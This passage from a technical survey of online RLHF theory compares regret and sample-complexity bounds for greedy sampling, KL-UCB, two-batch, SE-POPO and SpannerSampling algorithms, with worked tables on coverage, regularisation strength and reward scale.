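| One in a million | 11 billion | 1 million | 500,000 |

Sampling from π₀ removes the delay in finding the better response that the wrong reward estimate causes, but not the delay that π₀ causes. It therefore can't solve the learner's problem in the construction that Xie and colleagues use against online DPO, where π₀ rarely produces the better response.

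Drawing both responses from π₀ shortens the wait further in this table, but it doesn't use what the learner has found out. Suppose the estimate at q = 1 per cent has become correct and places A 0.5 above B. Drawing one response from each policy now gives a mixed pair in almost every round, whereas drawing both from π₀ still gives one only about once every 51 rounds.

The same choice changes the bounds for greedy sampling. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues takes a¹ from the greedy policy and a² from π₀. Let Δ be the error of the reward estimate and m its average under π₀. Since the draws are independent,

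E[(Δ(a¹) − Δ(a²))²] = E[(Δ(a¹) − m)²] + Var_π₀(Δ).

The last term does not depend on the greedy policy. Every round therefore adds information about the error under π₀, however lopsided the greedy policy has become. By the averaging argument of Wang and colleagues, Var_π₀(Δ) must fall like 1/t. The error that determines regret is at most K times as large, where K is the largest ratio of any candidate Gibbs policy to π₀. Total regret is then at most of order

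η · K · log T · log(N·T/δ),

with K no larger than min(e^η, 1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest reference probability.

This is much better than the factor e^(2η) in the earlier bound if π₀ makes no response very rare. With a uniform reference over two responses, K is at most 2, whereas e^(2η) is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 20. The exponential in the greedy bounds therefore comes from poor coverage, and a learner whose π₀ covers every response well avoids it. For a language model, p_min is practically zero because π₀ can produce endless strange texts, so the more useful quantity is how far the candidate reward functions can raise the probability of any of these texts.

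### Samplers that speed up optimisation

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different reason why the source of each response matters. They study how many gradient steps DPO needs rather than how many comparisons. In their basic analysis, each response has its own adjustable score, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the exact gradient of its loss.

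If both responses in each pair are sampled uniformly, the error in every estimated reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T steps. Shi and colleagues replace some of these pairs with pairs in which the current policy makes one response more likely than π₀ does and the other less likely. The error is then at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the two bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002.

The mixture works because the logistic function is flatter where the reward difference is large, so an error there produces a weaker gradient. Pairs with a large estimated difference should therefore be sampled more often, with weight proportional to 2 + e^z + e^(−z) for a difference z. The 2 comes from uniform pairs and the rest from the deliberately unequal pairs. With differences of at most 1, the weights vary by only about 27 per cent, but this is enough to cancel the main error term in each step.

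Uniform sampling gives every response the same chance, so this analysis doesn't address responses that nobody has sampled. With noisy gradients, the mixture's guaranteed error bound is about 14 times the noise level. Shi and colleagues leave open how badly uniform sampling does in that case.

They also tested four samplers on language models. They used the same fixed reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results, and trained each method for three iterations, with three random seeds in the later iterations. The figures are win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

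| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from π₀ | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixture by Shi and colleagues | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Sampling at least one response from the current policy clearly helped. Sampling the other from π₀ made no consistent difference, which suggests that lock-in was not a problem in these short runs. The mixture's lead on Iterative-Prompt is smaller than the variation between its seeds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores are not enough and that they lacked the resources for public benchmarks.

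### Two batches of comparisons

The 2024 algorithm by Zhao and colleagues uses π₀ first and the learned policy afterwards. It has no bonus and updates the sampling policy only once:

1. Draw m prompts and, for each, two responses from π₀. Ask people which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward function by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
3. Draw n new prompts and, for each, two responses from the intermediate policy. Ask people again.
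4. Refit the reward function to both batches and return its Gibbs policy.

To come within order ε of the optimum, the algorithm needs

m ≈ η² · D² · log N and n ≈ η/ε · log N,

apart from constants and a factor e^B for rewards of size up to B. The coverage coefficient D² affects only m, and the target accuracy ε matters for m only through a logarithm. For a small enough ε, the total is therefore of order 1/ε.

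Coverage contributes an additive term because the first batch only has to make the reward estimate roughly right. Zhao and colleagues choose the first batch's size, m, so that the error is at most 1/η on every response, after removing any shift that all responses to a prompt share. The estimate after both batches is at least as accurate. Regret depends on the squared error under the Gibbs policy of some reward between this final estimate and the truth. That reward differs from the first estimate by at most 2/η, so exp(η × reward) and its normalising sum each differ by a factor of at most e². The Gibbs policies of the two rewards therefore differ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, on every response.

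From this point on, the intermediate policy covers everything that matters, and the factor 55 does not depend on η or D². The second batch can reduce the remaining error at the usual rate of 1/n, without a further penalty for π₀'s poor coverage.

Suppose η = 10, D² = 99 and ε = 0.001, and set the remaining factors to 1. The first batch needs 9,900 comparisons and the second 10,000. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that multiplies η/ε by a policy ratio. With a ratio of 100, that bound gives a million comparisons. Older analyses, which squared both the ratio and 1/ε, would give ten billion. The additive bound is smaller than the multiplicative one only at fairly high accuracy, which with these coefficients means ε below about 0.1.

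D² can be very large because it compares the worst response to the worst prompt with an average over all prompts. If a million equally common prompts each had the three responses above, with a separate score for every response, D² would be about 99 million. A reward model that generalises across prompts avoids this. For a linear reward with d features, some reference policy has a D² of order d, but a developer's fine-tuned model may not be that policy.

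Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

comparisons, for η above 4 and ε below 1/256. Their hard problem has M prompts with two responses each. One response has reward ½ + c, the other has reward ½, and the prompts reveal nothing about one another. Telling the two apart takes about 1/c² observations per prompt. While ηc is small, not knowing the better response costs about ηc² in the objective. If this cost equals ε, then 1/c² equals η/ε, and M prompts need about M times as many observations. The number of candidate reward functions is 2^M, so M is proportional to log N.

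The lower bound matches the size of the second batch. It does not show that the first batch has to be as large as η²D², so the algorithm might use more samples for coverage than it needs.

In a small simulation with five responses and a uniform π₀, Zhao and colleagues compared collecting pairs in two equal batches with drawing the same total number from π₀ alone. The two-batch method came much closer to the optimum. But a uniform reference over five responses has good coverage, so the simulation tests the benefit of the second batch, not what happens when π₀ gives the good responses very little probability.

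### Coverage that improves during training

If the current policy supplies the data, its own coverage of π⋆ matters and, starting from π₀'s coverage, can improve with every update. Kim and colleagues study this improvement in a version of online DPO that draws both responses from the current policy, collects them in large batches and fits each new policy only to the latest batch. They assume that policies have the Gibbs form with a linear reward.

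After the first batch, the learner's parameters are within some distance of the optimal ones. If the batch is large enough, every policy within that distance covers π⋆ better than π₀ does. The next batch of the same size is therefore more informative and reduces the distance again. Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per batch if the batch size exceeds a threshold set by the worst coverage among policies near π⋆. In the worst case, a learner that draws all its data from π₀ has an error of at least order √(C/n), where C is the corresponding coverage coefficient.

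They put the total number of comparisons at about C · log(1/ε) for the online learner and C/ε² for the offline one, where ε is the error in the policy's parameters. The online figure can't hold for arbitrarily small ε with a fixed C. Each noisy choice gives limited information, so in the worst case no learner's parameter error can fall faster than about 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The result is more convincing as an account of how quickly a learner leaves a region of poor coverage than as an account of its final accuracy.

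It also explains why the lower bound of Xie and colleagues doesn't settle the question. Kim and colleagues point out that the argument for it concerns how long it takes to sample the good response even once, not how fast the error falls afterwards. Their own learner still depends on the coverage of π₀, because the first batch must be large enough to contain the rare responses. They propose to remove this dependence with a sampler designed in advance to cover all feature directions, after which two rounds suffice.

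Huang and colleagues connect coverage directly to performance. For any policy π that satisfies the usual limits on its ratio to π₀, they prove that

average ratio of π⋆ to π ≤ 1 + κ · η · [J(π⋆) − J(π)],

where κ grows roughly like e^(2η) for rewards between 0 and 1. A policy close to the optimum in value must therefore cover the optimal policy, so a learner that exploits a good policy is also exploring in a useful way.

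Without regularisation this fails. If two arms have almost equal rewards, a policy that always plays the slightly worse one loses almost nothing and never samples the better one. The KL penalty rules this out only when it is fairly strong. At η = 1, κ is about 9.3, so a policy with a shortfall of 0.01 has an average ratio of at most 1.09. At η = 10, the bound for the same shortfall is 49 million. Suppose π⋆ splits its probability equally between two kinds of answer and the learner almost never produces one of them. By the identity for regret, the shortfall is then only about (log 2)/η, or 0.03 at η = 20.

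Huang and colleagues use the lemma to choose among imperfect reward models, such as one trained for a related task or a score that measures overlap with an expert's summary. Each has its own Gibbs policy, and one of these may cover π⋆ far better than π₀ does. Their algorithm estimates the value of each policy from human comparisons and collects data with the most promising one. It also considers a policy fitted to all the data so far, which eventually outperforms the imperfect models. The second response in each comparison comes from π₀.

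With W reward models, regret from this part of the algorithm is at first of order W√T, which can be far lower than the regret of a learner starting from scratch. Over long runs, total regret is of order √T, and the leading term no longer depends on the complexity of the policy class. But at large η, the run may have to be extremely long before this bound applies, because the proof relies on the same factor κ.

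### Cheap draws and expensive judgements

So far, a person has had to judge every sampled response. Foster and colleagues count sampled responses and reward labels separately, because a developer can draw 10,000 responses from a model cheaply, but paying people to assess them all is expensive. They study policies of the Gibbs form with a linear reward. The labels are numerical ratings, though the main algorithm extends to comparisons.

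Bonuses can make the number of labels independent of coverage, as XPO does. Foster and colleagues prove that the draws can't escape it. For rewards up to 1 and at least η³ features, any algorithm that doesn't label a constant fraction of all possible responses needs at least about

min(e^(η/2), C)

draws in the worst case, where C limits the largest ratio of π⋆ to π₀. In the proof, one hidden response has a high reward. The learner can find it by drawing from π₀ about C times, or by guessing a reward function that points towards it, which is hopeless in many dimensions.

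Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs from π₀ for each prompt and requests labels only for a pair whose features differ from those of the pairs already labelled. The number of labels stays small however many pairs it draws.
2. It repeatedly fits a reward function, draws one response from π₀ and another from a modified Gibbs policy, and requests labels for both. The modified policy ignores the estimated reward wherever the labelled pairs provide too little information. The algorithm obtains its responses by drawing from π₀ and rejecting most of them.

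For ε below 1/η, the number of labels is of order η · d²/ε for d features and does not depend on coverage. The number of draws is proportional to C. Finding a rare good response therefore takes more computing time rather than more human effort, as long as its features distinguish it from the others.

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can't keep both its number of labels and its running time manageable if it explores only with policies from the candidate class, even if the running time may grow with e^η. The proof assumes that certain logic problems take exponential time, as most computer scientists believe. The result covers XPO, which explores by adding a bonus to its training loss. Finding the right exploratory policy is hard because a slightly wrong one produces almost only uninformative responses.

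Coverage can also be worse for whole responses than for single tokens. If π⋆ gives each token at most twice its probability under π₀, the ratio for a response of 100 tokens can reach 2¹⁰⁰. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that explores token by token and depends only on the largest ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example. The algorithm requires π⋆ to have a simple linear form at every token, which a linear reward for whole responses does not guarantee.

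SpannerSampling's final policy exists only as a procedure for filtering draws from π₀, so even after training, each answer can take about C draws. If π₀ makes good responses 10,000 times too rare, SpannerSampling reduces the number of human labels needed but may need about 10,000 draws for each answer.

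## How weak the regularisation is and how large the rewards are

A good response can be rare under the reference policy, and the larger η is, the rarer a wrong reward estimate can make it. The guarantees for greedy sampling include a factor of e^(2η) for this second effect. The factor is about 7 at η = 1 but about 500 million at η = 10, which is so large that the guarantee gives no information about any training run a developer could afford.

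### When the logarithmic bound begins to apply

A regret bound is informative only if it is below the total regret of a learner that does as badly as possible in every round. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy's regret is at most η/2 per round. It is also at most 2, because regret is the divergence from π⋆ divided by η, and the log-ratio between two candidate policies never exceeds 2η.

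The table shows when Wang and colleagues' explicit bound for numerical rewards falls below this limit, for a class of only two reward functions and a failure probability of 5 per cent. For two responses that are equally likely under π₀, the last column gives the average wait for the one with the lower estimated reward when the gap is 1, the largest possible.

| η | e^(2η) | Rounds until the bound is informative | Average wait for the underrated response |
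|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 690,000 | 3.7 rounds |
| 5 | 22,026 | 6.8 billion | 149 rounds |
| 10 | 485 million | 650 trillion | 22,027 rounds |

The theorems on lock-in and on logarithmic regret are therefore compatible. At η = 10, a learner that waits 22,000 rounds for the better response loses at most 44,000, while the bound for the same period allows a loss of about 130 trillion. The logarithm describes how regret grows long after such a wait has ended. The delay of ½ · exp(η/8) rounds that Xie and colleagues prove for online DPO is also consistent with the bound at every η, since e^(η/8) is smaller than e^(2η).

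Wu and colleagues left open whether the guarantee for greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. A construction by Xie and colleagues shows that it does, if the guarantee must hold for every reference policy and every way of breaking ties. The construction meets the assumptions of the greedy theorem, and it still works if one response in each pair comes from π₀. A learner that breaks ties in favour of π₀ can lose exp(η/8)/16 before the delay ends, or about 17,000 at η = 100. This is far below the e^(2η) factor in the bound that Wang and colleagues prove for the same algorithm under the Bradley–Terry model.

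*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites Xie and colleagues for the claim that passive exploration is provably suboptimal when good responses are unlikely to appear by chance, a condition the result depends on.

With numerical rewards, though, the loss from greedy sampling can grow exponentially with η even when π₀ is uniform. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, B does so with probability 0.5, and the learner fits a separate score to each. There is a 40 per cent chance that A's first trial gives 0, in which case the learner scores A at 0 and soon scores B near 0.5. It then produces A about once in 1 + e^(η/2) rounds. At η = 20 the wait is 22,000 rounds and the total loss is about 2,300. The chance of a bad start does not fall as η rises, so the expected loss over a long run grows exponentially.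 Comparisons with responses drawn from a uniform π₀ would prevent this particular delay.

### What no algorithm can avoid

A better algorithm can avoid the exponential factor, but some regret is inevitable. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the regret for a problem without prompts. The learner produces one of K responses, each with its own reward, and observes a noisy numerical reward for it. The upper bounds are for a version of KL-UCB, which adds an exploration bonus. The lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including greedy sampling, on the hardest problem of this kind.

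| Regularisation | KL-UCB loses at most about | Any algorithm can lose at least about |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | ηK · log²T | ηK · log(T/(η²K)) |
| η above √(T/K) | √(KT · log T) | √(KT)/log K |

The table leaves out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors, and the lower bound in the last row requires at least nine responses.

The change occurs near η = √(T/K) because a learner that divides T rounds evenly among K responses can estimate each reward only to within about √(K/T). An error Δ of this size multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(ηΔ). As long as ηΔ is below 1, the policy hardly changes, and the loss per round is of order ηΔ², as in the quadratic relation between reward errors and regret. Once ηΔ is well above 1, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the higher estimate. If that response is actually the worse one, the loss is the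 full Δ per round, as it would be without regularisation.

With K = 4 responses and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(T/K) is 500 and the rewards are known to within about 0.002. When η = 500, ηK and √(KT) are both 2,000, but when η = 20, ηK is only 80.

The logarithms move this boundary considerably. At η = 20 and with all constants set to 1, ηK · log²T is about 15,300, while √(KT · log T) is about 7,400. The second bound also holds at small η, so it is the better one here, and the logarithmic bound is better only below η ≈ 10. The lower bound at η = 20 is about 515. The best achievable regret is therefore somewhere between the hundreds and the thousands, whereas the greedy bound contains e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

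The lower bound for strong regularisation needs a problem in which many rewards are uncertain at once. In the usual hard bandit problem, the learner must find one response slightly better than the rest. Strong regularisation keeps the optimal policy close to π₀, which gives that response a probability of only about 1/K, so overlooking it adds only about ηΔ²/K to the regret. Ji and colleagues instead make about half of the rewards uncertain. The learner misjudges some fixed fraction of them, and the small losses add up to about ηΔ² a round. With Δ² of order K/t in round t, the total regret over T rounds is of order ηK · log T. To make one problem hard in every round, they draw the unknown rewards from a continuous range, so that some are always too close to tell apart at the accuracy the learner has reached.

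They also simulated KL-UCB with four responses for a million rounds. The rewards were Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, and for each η they varied Δ and recorded the worst regret. Without regularisation, the regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With η between 5 and 500, its growth slowed over time, and more so at smaller η. These runs support the theory for an algorithm with a bonus, but they did not include greedy sampling.

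### When the greedy bound is the smaller one

The bounds of Wang and colleagues give a direct comparison between greedy sampling and KL-UCB. For numerical rewards, the greedy bound is smaller when, up to constants,

e^(2η) · log T ≤ d,

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. The greedy bound pays e^(2η) · log T for doing without a bonus, and the general bound for KL-UCB pays d for the worst possible sequence of surprises. In the earlier example with a million responses, exactly one of which has a reward of 1, d is about a million. Over a million rounds, the condition then holds up to η ≈ 5.6.

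For K responses with separate rewards, d is of order K · log T, so the condition becomes η ≤ ½ · log K. This allows η up to about 0.7 with four responses and 3.5 with a thousand. But Ji and colleagues' sharper analysis gives KL-UCB a bound of ηK · log²T, which removes greedy sampling's advantage in this case. The greedy bound contains log N, the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which is also of order K · log T when every response has its own score. The greedy bound is therefore about e^(2η) · ηK · log²T, which is not smaller than the KL-UCB bound at any η. The condition compares proven bounds, so a better proof for either algorithm could change the result.

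Wang and colleagues extend the comparison to human choices with an algorithm that keeps the learned policy greedy and changes only how the opposing response is chosen. The algorithm samples the first response from the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate, then picks the response whose reward relative to the first is most uncertain given the data. In the two-response example of lock-in, it therefore always compares A with B, whichever one the policy produces and whatever the value of η.

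Comparing each response with its most uncertain rival removes the exponential factor, because regret in a round is at most η/8 times the squared spread of the reward errors. The spread is the difference between the largest and smallest error across all responses. This bound holds for every Gibbs policy, so the proof doesn't have to transfer errors from one policy to another. The comparisons reduce the spread directly, and total regret is at most of order ηd · log(N·T/δ), or √(dT) if that is smaller. The regret doesn't count the rival response, which may be poor, and searching all possible responses for the most uncertain rival is impractical for a language model.

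For general preferences, the greedy bound contains e^(3η), so it is smaller than the optimistic one only if e^(3η) · log T is below d. A second bound for greedy sampling is of order η · e^η · d, up to logarithmic factors, so leaving out the uncertain opponent increases the regret bound by at most a factor of e^η.

The small simulation by Wang and colleagues used ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling did better at small and moderate η, but they report that KL-UCB had lower regret once regularisation was weak enough. Their discussion does not give the value of η at which the crossover occurs.

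Under their condition, the crossover should come early. The problem has only nine combinations of prompt and response, so the eluder dimension is at most about 9 · log T, and the greedy bound can be smaller only up to η ≈ 1.1. If "moderate" includes the tested values of 3 and 10, greedy sampling performed well even at values of η where its bound is not the smaller one. The simulation supports the direction of the trade-off but not the predicted crossover point. A large theoretical bonus may have hurt KL-UCB's performance.

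When η is large, greedy sampling is almost deterministic. With η = 2,000, a difference of 0.01 in estimated reward gives odds of e^20, or about 485 million to one. The learner then behaves like an ordinary greedy bandit algorithm, which can keep choosing an inferior arm after an unlucky start. Wang and colleagues explain greedy sampling's higher regret at large η in the same way.

### When nearly every comparison has the same outcome

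All of these results for human choices assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst response beats the best in at least 27 per cent of comparisons. Many preferences are much stronger. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of a question with a single correct answer. If nearly everyone prefers the correct answer, the Bradley–Terry model needs a large reward gap to represent this. Chen and colleagues call the width of the reward range R_max.

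A large reward gap makes comparisons uninformative because their outcome is almost certain. If the better response wins with probability p, the statistical information one comparison gives about the size of the gap is proportional to p(1 − p).

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Comparisons needed to match one between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 5.5 |
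| 5 | 99.3% | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,507 |

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 11, 10 and 0. A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons, so a few dozen comparisons between them usually reveal which is better. A loses to C about once in 60,000 comparisons, and B loses to C about once in 22,000. A learner that compares A and B only with C has to count these rare losses to find out which of the two is better.

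This is the source of the factor exp(R_max) in earlier guarantees. The factor e^(2η) arises because the learner seldom collects the pair that would correct its estimate when η is large, whereas at large R_max it may collect many pairs and still learn little from each. Stronger regularisation makes rare responses appear sooner but does not make any particular comparison more informative.

In the proofs, the factor arises when the learner converts an error in a choice probability into an error in a reward difference. It is about 5 for reward differences of up to 1 and can reach 22,000 for differences of up to 10. Wang and colleagues work with squared errors, so their argument would square this factor.

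Taking the second response from π₀ helps against lock-in but can make this problem worse. It keeps both responses in the data when rewards are small. But once the policy is far better than π₀, the policy's response wins almost every time, even if it is much worse than the best available response. Li and Yan's example with very large rewards has the same structure. Chen and colleagues argue that any opponent much weaker than the current policy has this drawback.

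### Raising the standard of comparison

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. The opponent is at first the reference policy π₀.
2. For T rounds, people compare one response from the learner's current policy with one from the opponent. After each comparison, the learner updates its policy with an exploration bonus.
3. A random mixture of all the policies from these T rounds becomes the next opponent.
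4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for about R_max intervals and returns the last mixture.

The bonus in step 2 favours reward functions under which the resulting policy would beat the opponent most often, whereas earlier algorithms favour those under which it would earn the highest reward. The predicted win rate cannot exceed 1, so once it is close to 1, raising the rewards further barely increases the bonus.

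The analysis uses preference regret, which in each round is the optimal policy's chance of beating the opponent minus the learner's chance of beating the same opponent. The optimal policy here maximises the true reward alone, without a KL penalty. Against a weak opponent, preference regret can be small even when the loss of reward is large. If the best response has reward 10, the learner's has 9 and the opponent's has 0, the two win rates differ by only 0.00008. If the opponent's response also has reward 9, they differ by 0.23.

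Chen and colleagues prove that if the reward of the learner's response is at most one point higher than that of the opponent's, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win rate. With a good enough opponent, the conversion factor is therefore linear in R_max instead of exponential.

A good opponent is not available at the start, but even a poor one allows some progress. If the best response has a much higher reward than the opponent's, it wins almost every comparison. A policy with low preference regret must then win nearly as often, so its reward must be clearly higher than the opponent's. A win rate of 75 per cent, for example, corresponds to a reward lead of 1.1 points. Each interval therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount, and after about R_max intervals the opponent is close enough to the optimum for the conversion to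 work.

The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimal reward is of order

d · R_max⁷ · log N / ε²,

where d is the number of features in the preference model and N the number of candidate reward functions. This was the first bound for the problem without a factor exponential in R_max. The seventh power is still very large. With other constants set to 1, R_max⁷ exceeds exp(R_max) until R_max is about 21.5. At R_max = 10 the two are ten million and 22,000. The result therefore shows that the exponential is avoidable in principle, but the new guarantee is not smaller for moderate rewards.

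The theorem also requires the penalty weight to shrink faster than 1/√T, so η has to grow faster than √T. For a million rounds, η would be above about 1,000. Ji and colleagues find that regularisation no longer helps in this range, and the bound accordingly has 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The result also assumes that the choice probabilities themselves are linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it beyond this case with a more general measure of complexity. The linear assumption still contributes to the result, because it lets the learner apply what it knows about one pair to another without inverting the logistic function. Zhang and colleagues also bound preference regret, but assume linear rewards instead. In their algorithm, the width of the confidence interval for a reward difference is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible gap, which again grows exponentially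 with the reward scale. Their practical version replaces this width with one computed from the typical uncertainty of recent comparisons, so the exponential factor affects the guarantee but not the size of the bonus they use.

Chen and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects an eight-billion-parameter language model trained by iterative DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, the model beat its starting point on 91.2 per cent of prompts when both responses came from the previous policy, and on 89.4 per cent when one came from π₀. After two iterations, the figures were 87.0 and 86.8 per cent.

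They report a much larger difference in average reward, but the values printed for the third iteration contradict their text by favouring sampling from π₀. The main results for the same algorithm suggest that the two numbers were swapped. If so, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both responses came from the previous policy, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from π₀. That fits their theory, although Shi and colleagues found no consistent difference in win rates between the same two samplers.

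On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3 per cent, only slightly above XPO's 73.0 and iterative DPO's 72.4. The tested version leaves out the part of the bonus that requires fresh responses from the policy being trained, because generating them was too slow.

### Converting practical settings into η

To apply any of these results to a training run, a developer has to put the rewards on the theory's scale. The standard reward-model formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses unbounded scores, so a penalty weight alone does not determine how strong the regularisation is. The Gibbs policy depends only on the reward multiplied by η. If scores range over B points and the penalty has weight β, dividing the scores by B gives

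η = B/β

on rewards between 0 and 1. This rescaling leaves the policy unchanged, but it does not make people's choices less certain. The chance of preferring one response to another becomes the logistic function of B times the rescaled difference, so B still determines how informative a comparison is.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give an idea of how large B is. On one set of test prompts, the average score under iterative DPO rose from −6.02 after the first iteration to −0.02 after the third, so the scores of two responses to the same prompt must sometimes differ by at least 6 points. With B = 6, a penalty weight of 1 gives η = 6 and a factor e^(2η) of about 163,000, while a weight of 0.1 gives η = 60 and a factor of about 10⁵².

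The trained model provides another check, which does not require the range of the scores. Under the fitted reward, the Gibbs policy does at least as well as π₀ on the regularised objective. Its gain in average reward must therefore be at least its KL penalty, and a gain on rescaled rewards cannot exceed 1. It follows that

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ η.

For example, if a model's responses are 200 tokens long and the average log-ratio to π₀ is 0.1 per token, the divergence is 20, so η must be at least 20. A modest change in each token's probability is therefore enough to make the greedy bound useless for a realistic number of comparisons. This calculation assumes that training has reached the exact Gibbs policy, but in practice training only approximates that policy.

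A large η on this scale doesn't by itself imply lock-in. The log-ratio compares exact texts, so it also grows when the model changes its tone or punctuation throughout a response, even if no kind of answer becomes rare.

Human disagreement limits the other exponential, exp(R_max). If people choose the worse response in at least 5 per cent of comparisons, even between the best and worst responses, the reward gap is at most log(95/5), or about 2.9, and exp(R_max) is at most 19. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the gap can reach 6.9 and exp(R_max) can reach 999. Large values of exp(R_max) are therefore more likely with consistent automatic labels, or with responses so bad that nobody would choose them, than with close judgements between two competent answers.

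## First response or whole policy: which regret should be counted

A developer could avoid the exponential factors by choosing a small η. But KL-regularised regret compares the learner with the best policy near π₀, and at small η that policy may itself earn little reward. A learner can then have zero regret and still produce mostly poor responses.

### What the regularised optimum gives up

Let p be the probability that π₀ produces the best response to a prompt, and let R_max be that response's reward. A policy that always produced it would earn R_max and incur a KL penalty of log(1/p)/η. The objective of the optimal policy π⋆ is at least as high, and its expected reward is at least as high as its objective, because the penalty is never negative. Therefore

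R_max − E_π⋆[R⋆] ≤ log(1/p)/η.

If p is one in a million, log(1/p) is about 13.8, so an η of about 276 is enough to keep the loss at or below 0.05, whatever rewards the other responses have.

At this η, e^η is about 10¹²⁰ and e^(2η) about 10²⁴⁰. The greedy bounds of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues contain such factors, so they are too large to be useful for any feasible training run. Zhao and colleagues' bound for the optimistic KL-UCB contains η itself instead of an exponential in η. For a greedy learner that samples its second response from π₀, the largest policy ratio can replace the exponential in the bound. That ratio is at most a million if π₀ gives every response a probability of at least one in a million.

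Many problems need an η smaller than 276. If the best response has a reward g higher than the others, which all have equal rewards, π⋆ loses about g/(1 + p · exp(ηg)). The table sets p to one in a million.

| η | Loss with a lead of 1 | Loss with a lead of 0.1 | General limit | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.100 | 1.38 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 17 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.81 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
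| 100 | 0.00 | 0.098 | 0.14 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 276 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 10²⁴⁰ |

With a lead of 1, η = 17 is enough to bring the loss below 0.05. The hardest case is a lead of about 0.055, which requires an η of about 209 to reach the same loss. But even at η = 17, the greedy factor e^(2η) is far too large for the bound to be useful.

When η is very small, the reference policy π₀ is already close to the regularised optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most η/8, so at η = 0.4 it is within 0.05 of the optimum before any comparisons are collected. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes this point about offline learning with H successive decisions. Its guarantee contains an exponential factor that grows with H. Setting η in proportion to 1/H² controls this factor but also changes the objective, and π₀ may then reach the desired accuracy without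 any data.

The same algebra applies to a learner that has not yet reached the optimum. In any round, the true reward it loses is at most its KL-regularised regret plus log(1/p)/η. The second term is the same in every round, so with a fixed η the total loss of reward can grow linearly even if the regularised regret grows only logarithmically.

A developer who knows the number of rounds T in advance could choose η to balance the two terms. With numerical rewards and the KL-UCB bound, the best η is of order √T, and so is the total loss, which matches the classical rate for bandits without a penalty. The logarithmic rate therefore doesn't improve how the loss scales with T when the goal is true reward. The greedy bound requires a much smaller η, because e^(2η) exceeds T once η is above about ½ · log T. The guaranteed loss per round then falls only as 2 · log(1/p)/log T.

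Actual regret may grow much more slowly with η. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, regularised regret followed a log T curve at small η and a √T curve at large η. As η increased, total regret after 10,000 rounds first rose in proportion to η and then levelled off, with no sign of exponential growth. The simulated problems had five or ten features, so they don't include a case where π₀ produces a good response only once in a million draws.

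### Counting only the top-ranked response

Kang proposes to leave the Gibbs policy out of the measure altogether. Let a⋆(x) be the best response to x among those π₀ can produce, and â(x) the one that the fitted reward ranks first. One round's temperature-zero regret is

E[R⋆(x, a⋆(x)) − R⋆(x, â(x))],

averaged over prompts. The learner still draws its training responses from the Gibbs policy, and only the evaluation changes. Kang's reason is that developers often use a reward model to pick one output from several candidates, which requires the right choice but not the right probability for every alternative. Bandit theorists have long used a similar measure, called simple regret.

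Ranking the best response first can be much easier than learning the whole policy. If response A has a reward 0.5 higher than B's and people prefer it 62 per cent of the time, the chance that the estimate ranks A below B after 1,000 comparisons is less than one in ten trillion. The estimated lead is still slightly wrong, which at η = 1 adds about 0.0005 a round to the regularised regret. This per-round regret falls like 1/n after n comparisons, so its total grows logarithmically, while the chance of a wrong ranking falls exponentially, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

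But temperature-zero regret can also be far larger than regularised regret. In the earlier example with a million equally likely responses, only one of which has reward 1, a learner that favours the wrong response at η = 1 has a regularised regret of 0.0000017 a round and a temperature-zero regret of 1 a round. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the response with reward 1 first appears after about 500,000 rounds on average. By then, total regularised regret is about 0.9 and total temperature-zero regret is about 500,000.

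Kang proves, under realisability and two further conditions, that the expected temperature-zero regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit for any number of rounds. For offline RLHF with pairs from π₀, this regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Cutting it to a tenth then takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas under a 1/n rate it takes ten times as many in total.

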